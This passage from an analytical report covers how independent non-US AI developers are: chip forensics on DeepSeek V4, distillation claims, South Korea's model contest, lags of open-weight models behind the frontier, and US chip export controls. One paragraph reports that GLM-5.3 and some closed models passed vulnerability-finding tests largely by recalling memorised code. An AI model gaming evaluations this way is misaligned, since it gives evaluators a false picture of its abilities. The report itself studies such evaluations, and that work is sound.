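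When V4 came out, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei made a narrower claim, that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model. Quartz (2026) noted that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown.

Some physical evidence came in November from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue looks for traces of the hardware in the published weights. Before training, a program fills the model with random-looking numbers determined by a single starting number, called the seed. The chip splits this work among its processor cores, so each number's position in the model depends on how many cores the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips, including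 the H800, have 132 cores, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training overwrites most of the starting values but leaves a few almost unchanged.

DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduce the surviving values. With so many attempts, something will match by luck. The best chance match among N independent attempts should be about

√(2 ln N) = √(2 ln(6 × 10¹²)) ≈ 7.7

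standard deviations above the average. The strongest evidence for each of six recent Chinese models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro among them, lay between 49 and 1,385, all pointing to Blackwell. For 24 other models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, the method gave the right answer every time. A real Blackwell chip also reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, 445 of them exactly, while a Hopper chip failed, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report.

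That is strong evidence about where DeepSeek created the starting weights, but weaker evidence about where the months of training took place, because a developer could start a model on one machine and move it to another. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and the public code didn't yet include the data for V4-Pro. The weights also can't show where the chips were located. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that renting Blackwell chips abroad did not appear to be illegal for Chinese companies.

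DePue's finding and Huawei's claim can both be true. DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's for some of the later training of V4-Flash. If so, DePue estimates that V4-Pro took some 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, though he gives a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. Buying 2,000 to 2,500 chips at his price of about $70,000 each would cost $140 million to $175 million, around ten times the cost of the same run under the rental-price method used for V3.

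Running V4 on Chinese chips is much better established. TrendForce reports that chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese manufacturer, could run it on the day of release, whereas non-Nvidia chips had usually taken months to catch up. On September 30 DeepSeek published versions of its core software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a trade in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes them useful. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027.

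### Models trained without Nvidia

Epoch AI's (2026) best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. A plausible reason is that many small groups of chips can share the work of running a model, whereas pre-training requires thousands of chips to stay synchronized for weeks, and one fault can stop them all.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the post-training of DeepSeek's V4 models on a Huawei cluster, with all parameters trainable. The Shenzhen city government claims that the cluster used for V4-Pro had at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This was a real test of the chips, but the team started from weights that DeepSeek had already trained, so it skipped pre-training, the most expensive stage.

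Huawei has carried out the whole process itself. In April 2025 it described Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, all of them active, which it trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than V4-Pro took a year later, so Chinese chips could already complete a run of this size. The result was less impressive, since Huawei claimed scores competitive with R1, whose base model had needed about a third as much computation. Outsiders couldn't download Pangu Ultra to check those scores because Huawei offered it only to commercial customers.

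Two other companies have made newer claims. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, says it trained GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, but GLM-Image is an image generator, so this is weak evidence about large language models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained its language model LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", a term that implies specialized chips but doesn't identify their maker. Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia in the released weights. That result would be expected if Meituan's account is true, but it is less informative than a match would be, because traces can be lost in training.

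Such claims are hard to compare because few developers disclose what they used. Hugging Face audited the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site in May 2026 and found little information about training hardware for most of them. Zhipu was the only notable developer it could record as using Ascend chips. Even those chips aren't purely Chinese, since TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found Taiwanese and South Korean components in the Ascend 910C.

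### Distillation

DeepSeek's American rivals say it made up for its lack of chips by learning from their models. Distillation of this kind takes a few steps. The developer writes prompts in an area where its own model is weak, sends them to a stronger model and stores the answers. It throws out the bad ones, often with an automatic checker, and trains its own model to produce the rest. In symbols, it minimizes

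−Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the stronger model's answer, and p_S is the probability that the student, the model in training, gives to that token. The student improves at whatever the prompts cover. The stronger model can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student then learns from the grades.

*DeepSeek-V4* openly describes a form of distillation, which is easy to mistake for a confession. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other areas. The final model then wrote its own answers, and at each token DeepSeek adjusted it to reduce

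Σᵥ p_S(v) · log(p_S(v)/p_T(v)),

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary and p_T is the specialist's probability for that token. The vocabulary has around 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek can get all those probabilities from its own specialists, but a company that sells access to a closed model returns text and at most a few of them. This particular method therefore doesn't work on a rival's model.

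In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing, a campaign group that quotes the memo. Google has complained too, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Anthropic gave the most detail, saying it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check this because only Anthropic has the account records. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also compete with the companies they accuse.

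DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, in material published with the R1 paper in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but that the web pages it collected contained some. This is plausible because the web is full of chatbot text. Training on that text could also be enough to make a model call itself ChatGPT or Claude. DeepSeek's answer covers V3 and R1, but not V4.

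Distillation can't account for most of the knowledge in DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Even if each of the 150,000 exchanges yielded 10,000 tokens, which is a generous estimate, the total would be 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.005 percent of the model's pre-training data. DeepSeek's tests of its base models, before any post-training, support this. On one test of factual recall, V3.2 scored 28 percent and V4-Pro scored 55 percent. The obvious explanation is that V4-Pro is larger and was trained on more text.

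Even a small amount of text can matter in post-training, though. Since 1,000 good examples can be enough to fine-tune a capable model, 150,000 could noticeably improve its coding or tool use. Anthropic may also have missed some accounts. The case against MiniMax is stronger based on volume alone, because it made almost ninety times as many requests as DeepSeek.

So distillation probably explains some of the polish of recent Chinese models but little of their underlying knowledge. Comparing the same base model post-trained with and without a rival's answers would settle the question, but nobody has published that experiment.

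### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea's government had to define independence because it was funding the effort to achieve it. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build national models that would reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. The teams had to build their models from scratch. The ministry supported them with chips and data and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages.

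In early January 2026, critics accused three of the five of borrowing from Chinese developers. The head of a Korean AI company claimed that Solar Open, a model of about 100 billion parameters by the startup Upstage, was derived from a Zhipu model. He had compared a small set of weights from each model, those that rescale the signal between layers, and found that the two sets pointed in almost the same direction.

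That test is misleading for these particular weights. They all start at 1 and usually stay positive, so two unrelated models will look alike. If the weights in each model have average m and standard deviation s, and the two models have nothing to do with each other, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) is still about

m²/(m² + s²).

The value is 0.99 when the spread is 10 percent of the average. Subtracting the averages first removes the effect. Upstage showed outside experts its training logs and intermediate copies of the model, and the accuser apologized within days.

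Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, was correctly accused of taking the weights for its model's vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. The encoder turns images into numbers the language model can use. Naver admitted this but argued that the encoder was a standard part and that the core of the model was its own. Critics also found code resembling DeepSeek's in SK Telecom's entry. SK Telecom replied that the code was for running the model and had no bearing on how the company had trained the model.

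On January 15 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement and NC AI for its overall score. Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research advanced. The ministry accepted open-source designs but held that a team must at least train its own weights from scratch. It then reopened a place for one more team.

The ministry's rule is sensible because outsiders can check it, at least when a team keeps its logs. But it covers only one of the five inputs. A team could take its whole architecture from a Chinese paper, train on Nvidia chips and still count as independent. Naver could have complied by training its own encoder of the same design, which would have cost money without making the country less dependent on other people's ideas.

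Borrowed weights are also common outside national contests. Cisco (2026) studied whether such borrowing remains detectable after further training, using examples from Nvidia, which built some of its Nemotron models on Qwen. Switzerland's Apertus is easier to check than most models because its developers published the training data and code along with the weights. But it too ran on Nvidia chips and was well behind the frontier when it was released.

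### A joint program of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries with real AI skills but too few resources to keep up alone, build a frontier model together. Its 29 authors, from Oxford and many other institutions, argue that such a partnership could reach the frontier. They advocate the plan but don't test it in the memo.

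Their figures show why compute is the difficult part. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in known AI clusters, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined. The table gives their projections of the leader's spending.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
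| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The European Union has committed over €20 billion to AI computing, which would buy about one leading cluster in 2028. The projections assume that costs keep growing at past rates, 2.4x a year for training runs and 1.9x for clusters. Abecassis and colleagues also cite much higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive that a training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

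Following the frontier closely would take far less compute. At 35 percent of their peak speed, the 79,000 chips could do the arithmetic for V4-Pro's pre-training in about four days. They are spread over several countries and busy with other work, but about 5,000 of them in one place could finish in about two months. The main thing the bridge powers lack for a model like V4 is a team that has built one before.

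The memo is optimistic about finding one. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who moved to California long ago, and the most-cited researchers aren't necessarily the ones who know how to rescue a failing training run.

Abecassis and colleagues concede that the program would in practice use American chips, so it would not be isolated either. Its members would still depend on foreign hardware, even though they would no longer need foreign models.

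### How isolated these developers were

The table compares three of the models on the five shared inputs.

| | DeepSeek's V4-Pro | Huawei's Pangu Ultra | Upstage's Solar Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Open | Open | Open |
| Data | Public web and its own collections | Public web and its own collections | Public web, with government support |
| Others' models | Open-weight ones available; American services closed to it, though rivals say it used them | Open-weight ones available | Open-weight ones available, but the contest ruled out starting from them |
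| Chips | Restricted; the starting weights match Nvidia Blackwell | Restricted; used its own | Unrestricted |
| Infrastructure | Own data centers, possibly rented ones too | Its own | Partly government-funded |
| Result | Three to six months behind on reasoning, by its own estimate | Level with R1, by its own account | Through to the next round of the contest |

No recent model near the frontier came from a developer in real isolation. The developers in these cases could all read published research and download other people's models. Only chips were seriously restricted, and DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro came closest to the frontier, probably had Nvidia's best ones anyway. If DePue is right, DeepSeek is better evidence that advanced chips got past the restrictions than that a developer can keep up without such chips, though people often cite it as proof of the latter.

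Pangu Ultra and LongCat-2.0 have the best claims to independence from Nvidia. Their training suggests that a large company can train a big language model on other chips if it is willing to use more computation or accept a weaker result. But both developers could draw on the whole open literature.

DeepSeek's next model could be a better test. Industry sources told a Chinese newspaper that the company plans to train V5 on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If DeepSeek uses them from the start of training, and V5 trails the frontier by no more than V4 did, the lack of Nvidia chips will have mattered less than most people assumed. If V5 arrives late or falls further behind, the cause will be harder to identify, because American companies are also restricting access to their models.

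## The spread of open-weight models, and what is still published

DeepSeek, Huawei and Upstage could all download other developers' models, so how far behind an isolated developer falls depends partly on how good the free models are. The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). DeepSeek has since added V4.1 Flash to its V4 series. Google and OpenAI also release some open-weight models, such as Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, but keep their best ones closed.

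### How far the best open models trail

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, its analysts took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and identified the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

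The measured lag depends on how the analysts defined "significantly". Index scores are estimates, so the analysts recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. An open model could therefore count as level even if it was probably worse. When the analysts instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it appeared in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153 five months earlier, so by the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

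The gap also looks longer when measured in points. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The increase in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are losing ground, because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive. For example, the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 shrank from about 7 points in the earlier analysis to less than 3 in the later one.

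The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Its method comes from school testing, with models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))),

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. It would solve 93 percent of the tasks on which V4-Pro has an even chance.

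V4-Pro's measured lag depended on the choice of tests. It matched models only two months old on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but was eight months behind on CAISI's tests, which CAISI had committed to in advance and two of which were not public.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the June predecessor of GLM-5.3, with older closed models on cyber skills alone. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse.

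AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the open models have narrowed the gap on these tasks. It warns that the result does not support conclusions about other capabilities. It also does not treat the result as a forecast, because two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the distance to those two, but evaluators disagree about how far behind it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, estimated a lag of about four months on cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months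 on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

The table collects these results. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall ability to GPT-5.2, and the six months are the time between the two releases.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best one available each day, early 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | V4-Pro | 2 |
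| CAISI's general tests | V4-Pro | 8 |
| CAISI's general tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 and 5 |
| AISI's long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Two separate estimates of cyber skill | GLM-5.3 | 4, and 6 to 7 |
| Furniture assembly | Best one available | About 7 |

Most of the independent results fall between four and eight months. With that much disagreement, a change of a month or two from one report to the next means little.

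Kimi K3's performance is uneven across tasks. It beat the best models then available from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding, which prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary test in which K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to turn a browser flaw into an attack, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. *On Kimi K3*, by the commentator thezvi, estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, with a best guess of six.

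### Why the true lag may be longer

Followers may tune their models to public benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), read alongside the earlier evaluation, gives an example. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Anthropic's Opus 4.7. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and the older Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. PortBench tests a different skill, translating a program into another programming language, so tuning may not fully explain the wider gap.

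Models can also appear skilled because they remember code from training. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this inflates scores for both open-weight and closed models.

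Tuning to public benchmarks can't explain the result of one recent test, however. An Israeli company, A Security, built new web applications with hidden flaws, so no model could have seen them before. V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in each run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The company tested no Anthropic model, and each model worked inside A Security's own software, which may suit some models better than others.

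Closed developers also hold back some of their best work. Epoch's analysts can only rank models with enough public results, and their table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind mathematics system without a score. When Anthropic finished Mythos Preview, it gave access only to selected security teams (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). On CAISI's test of how well models build cyberattacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, the better of two publicly available American models scored 41, and GLM-5.2 scored 21. Comparing GLM-5.2 only with the public models would have missed almost half of the gap between it and Mythos Preview.

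Delays before release change the lag in a simple way. If the leader waits h_L months before releasing a model and the follower waits h_F, then

true lag = published lag + h_L − h_F.

If the leader waits two and a half months before releasing a model and the follower waits two weeks, a published lag of four months means a true lag of six. The two months that ChinaTalk adds to the American lead are an estimate of the difference between the two waits. Nobody outside the companies knows well how long either side waits.

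Withholding a model doesn't guarantee a long lead, however. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has argued that open release of such models is dangerous, so it has some reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 is.

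### Downloads and traffic

Meta announced in 2024 that its Llama models had been downloaded nearly 350 million times, a figure cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). The number of users could be lower or higher, because an automated system may fetch the same files every time it starts, and a company that downloads a model once may serve it to millions of people.

Modified versions are somewhat better evidence of use, because making one takes work. Many variants of Llama appeared after 2023. Since then, open-weight models and the developers who release them have both grown in number faster than their closed equivalents, according to research that Björkegren cites.

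Traffic is the closest measure of actual use. Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for paying customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. But the Fireworks figure comes from the company's funding announcement and is several months newer, and OpenAI's figure leaves out direct use of ChatGPT.

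OpenRouter lets software developers use many companies' models through one account. Among its most-used models, the Chinese share of traffic reportedly rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent in 2026. This much-repeated statistic is unconfirmed, and excluding less-used models may inflate the 2026 figure if American traffic is spread over more models.

OpenRouter's customers also differ from most users of AI. They pay by the token and can switch models by changing a line of code, so they respond quickly to price. The data exclude consumers with chatbot subscriptions, large firms with direct contracts, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on private servers. OpenRouter's data therefore probably overstate the general shift to Chinese models, but they omit the private use that matters most to an isolated developer.

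Shares of tokens are not shares of money, either. Björkegren cites two papers that found open-weight models 70 to 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. If Chinese models cost 80 percent less per token and made up 61 percent of tokens, their share of spending would be

(0.61 × 0.2)/(0.61 × 0.2 + 0.39) ≈ 24 percent.

The saving from using V4-Pro depends on which model it is compared with. One run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older flagships and $1.19 with V4-Pro. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found that V4-Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

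### What a download transfers

Once a model is downloaded and installed, its owner can run it in private, and the original developer can't change it or take it away. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A developer cut off from American services would value the same independence.

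Downloading an open-weight model saves a developer the computation needed to train one. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer with 1,000 H100 chips running at 35 percent of their peak speed would need more than six months to perform that many operations, even if it made no mistakes.

The largest models need a lot of hardware to run. K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, almost four times as much as the K2 Team's flagship. Developers without data-center chips have to use smaller models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, so a shortage of chips lengthens these developers' lag behind the frontier from months to as much as a year.

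A developer who has the weights can continue training the model, as the team in Shenzhen did with V4. Some licenses restrict what the developer may do with the result. Epoch's table, for example, lists Gemma 4 as restricted and V3.2 as unrestricted. Such terms matter to a company that risks a lawsuit, but probably much less to a secret state project.

An open-weight model can also produce training data for another model. Someone who holds the weights can see the full next-token probabilities, which closed services don't return, and no company can count their requests or block their access.

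Open models' value as research assistants is less certain. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. That was real work, but a program could check whether it had succeeded. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. Trouble with long plans would hurt a research assistant more, because experiments often run for days.

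A developer that downloads GLM-5.3 can improve it without knowing how Z.ai chose its data, which experiments failed or how the engineers fixed training runs that went wrong. Once further training stops helping, the developer has to pre-train a successor, and for that it needs this knowledge, which the weights don't contain.

### Companies disclose less, researchers more

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

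Comparing each company's scores over time removes the effect of the new entrants, but not that of the new questions. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon lost only 2. The clearest cases are companies that stopped disclosing a fact. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Releasing weights doesn't make a company transparent by this measure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, whose flagship models are closed, averaged about 40, based on the group averages that Wan and colleagues report. The index awards points for many things that wouldn't help a rival build a model, such as acceptable use policies. Companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers also scored higher, and DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't prepare one. An engineer could still learn more from DeepSeek's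 technical reports than from a closed company's longer list of policies.

Academic papers, by contrast, have become more open. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent.

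They then estimated how many of these papers another team could reproduce. An earlier study had succeeded with 86 percent of papers that shared code and data, and with 33 percent of those that shared only data. In 2024 another 27 percent of papers had open data but no open code, which gives

0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%.

The same calculation gives 28 percent for 2014. The estimate is rough because nobody reran the experiments and the two success rates come from only 22 papers. The increase in sharing is much better established, and it began before the conferences asked authors to fill in reproducibility checklists.

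The two findings are compatible because they describe different work. The index covers what 13 companies reveal about their flagship products, while the conference study covers only published papers and so excludes methods that companies keep secret.

Secrecy can raise the average share of papers that come with code and data. Suppose that universities write 80 of every 100 papers and share code and data for 70 percent of them, while companies write the other 20 and share for 20 percent. The overall rate is 60 percent. If the companies stop publishing, it rises to 70 percent, even though 20 fewer papers are published. An effect of this size can't account for a rise from 11 to 64 percent, so researchers' habits did change. The periods also hardly overlap, because the conference study ends in 2024 and the index fell the following year.

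More open conference papers make it easier for an isolated developer to use the field's shared research, but the wartime boycott suggests that these papers can't replace what the leading companies withhold.

### Companies that closed their models

Meta did more than any other American company to popularize open weights, but according to Epoch's table, it offers Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, only as a service. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. This was less of a change for Alibaba, which had already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025 while releasing those of other Qwen models.

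A company's decision to close its models isn't always permanent. OpenAI published the weights of its first language model, released the second in stages, and kept its language models closed from GPT-3 until August 2025, when it released the open-weight gpt-oss. A company can keep its flagship closed and give away a lesser model to attract developers, so the value to followers depends on how good the free model is.

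Chinese developers may come under pressure to release less. Policy analysts warned in July that Beijing might soon change its rules on open models (Shen, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026). Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks to run more safety tests. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

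Companies that depend on open models now lobby to keep them available. A Chinese blogger translated in ChinaTalk's *Open Models are the United Front of AI* claims that the US government planned to restrict American companies' use of open models after K3 appeared. More than 270 companies and organizations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter supporting open models, and K3 stayed legal. The blogger doubts that so many would have defended a closed Chinese model.

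If open-weight releases stopped, existing copies would keep working but become outdated. A developer that starts four months behind the leader, gets nothing more from outside and does research at a fifth of the leader's speed would fall another 0.8 months behind each month. After a year it would trail by almost 14 months.

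## Export controls on chips and on models

A developer can also lose foreign inputs when another government forbids their sale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricted access to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026.

### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. A company needs a license from BIS to send a listed item to a restricted destination. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which means the applicant has to show why it should get a license.

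Whether a chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls begin at 4,800.

These rules apply well beyond American territory. A chip made abroad can need an American license if its makers relied on American technology. BIS also controls some items because of what the buyer plans to do with them. Even within the United States, a company that gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is making what the law calls a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

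BIS can also inform a single company by letter that a particular transfer needs a license. Such an "is informed" letter binds the company at once, without the public comment period that usually accompanies a new rule.

### Chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rules, issued on October 7, 2022, covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. The original limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China the H800, which had slower links. In October 2023, BIS extended the rules to more chips, including the H800, and to more countries from which chips might reach China, as Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor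 and supercomputing activities* explains.

In December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how chip factories should check what they were making and for whom. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same month, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and, in some cases, for the weights of AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

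Policy on less advanced chips changed direction more than once. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200, and a formal rule in January 2026 attached conditions. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the United States.

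Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China under this policy, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover H200s and a similar AMD chip. China's known AI clusters held the equivalent of 231,000 H100s in October 2025, and an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have raised that known capacity to almost five times its October level.

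Very few H200s reached China. By May, about ten companies had permission to buy them but had received none, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Li (2026) also described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

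By then Beijing was a major obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and issued import licenses for the H200 one case at a time. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American license was thought to allow it to buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

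In November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of this generation of chips for the quarter that ended on October 25. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either customers paid for most of the chips in other quarters, they had not yet paid, or the count is wrong. On November 17 Nvidia announced that it no longer shipped these chips to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

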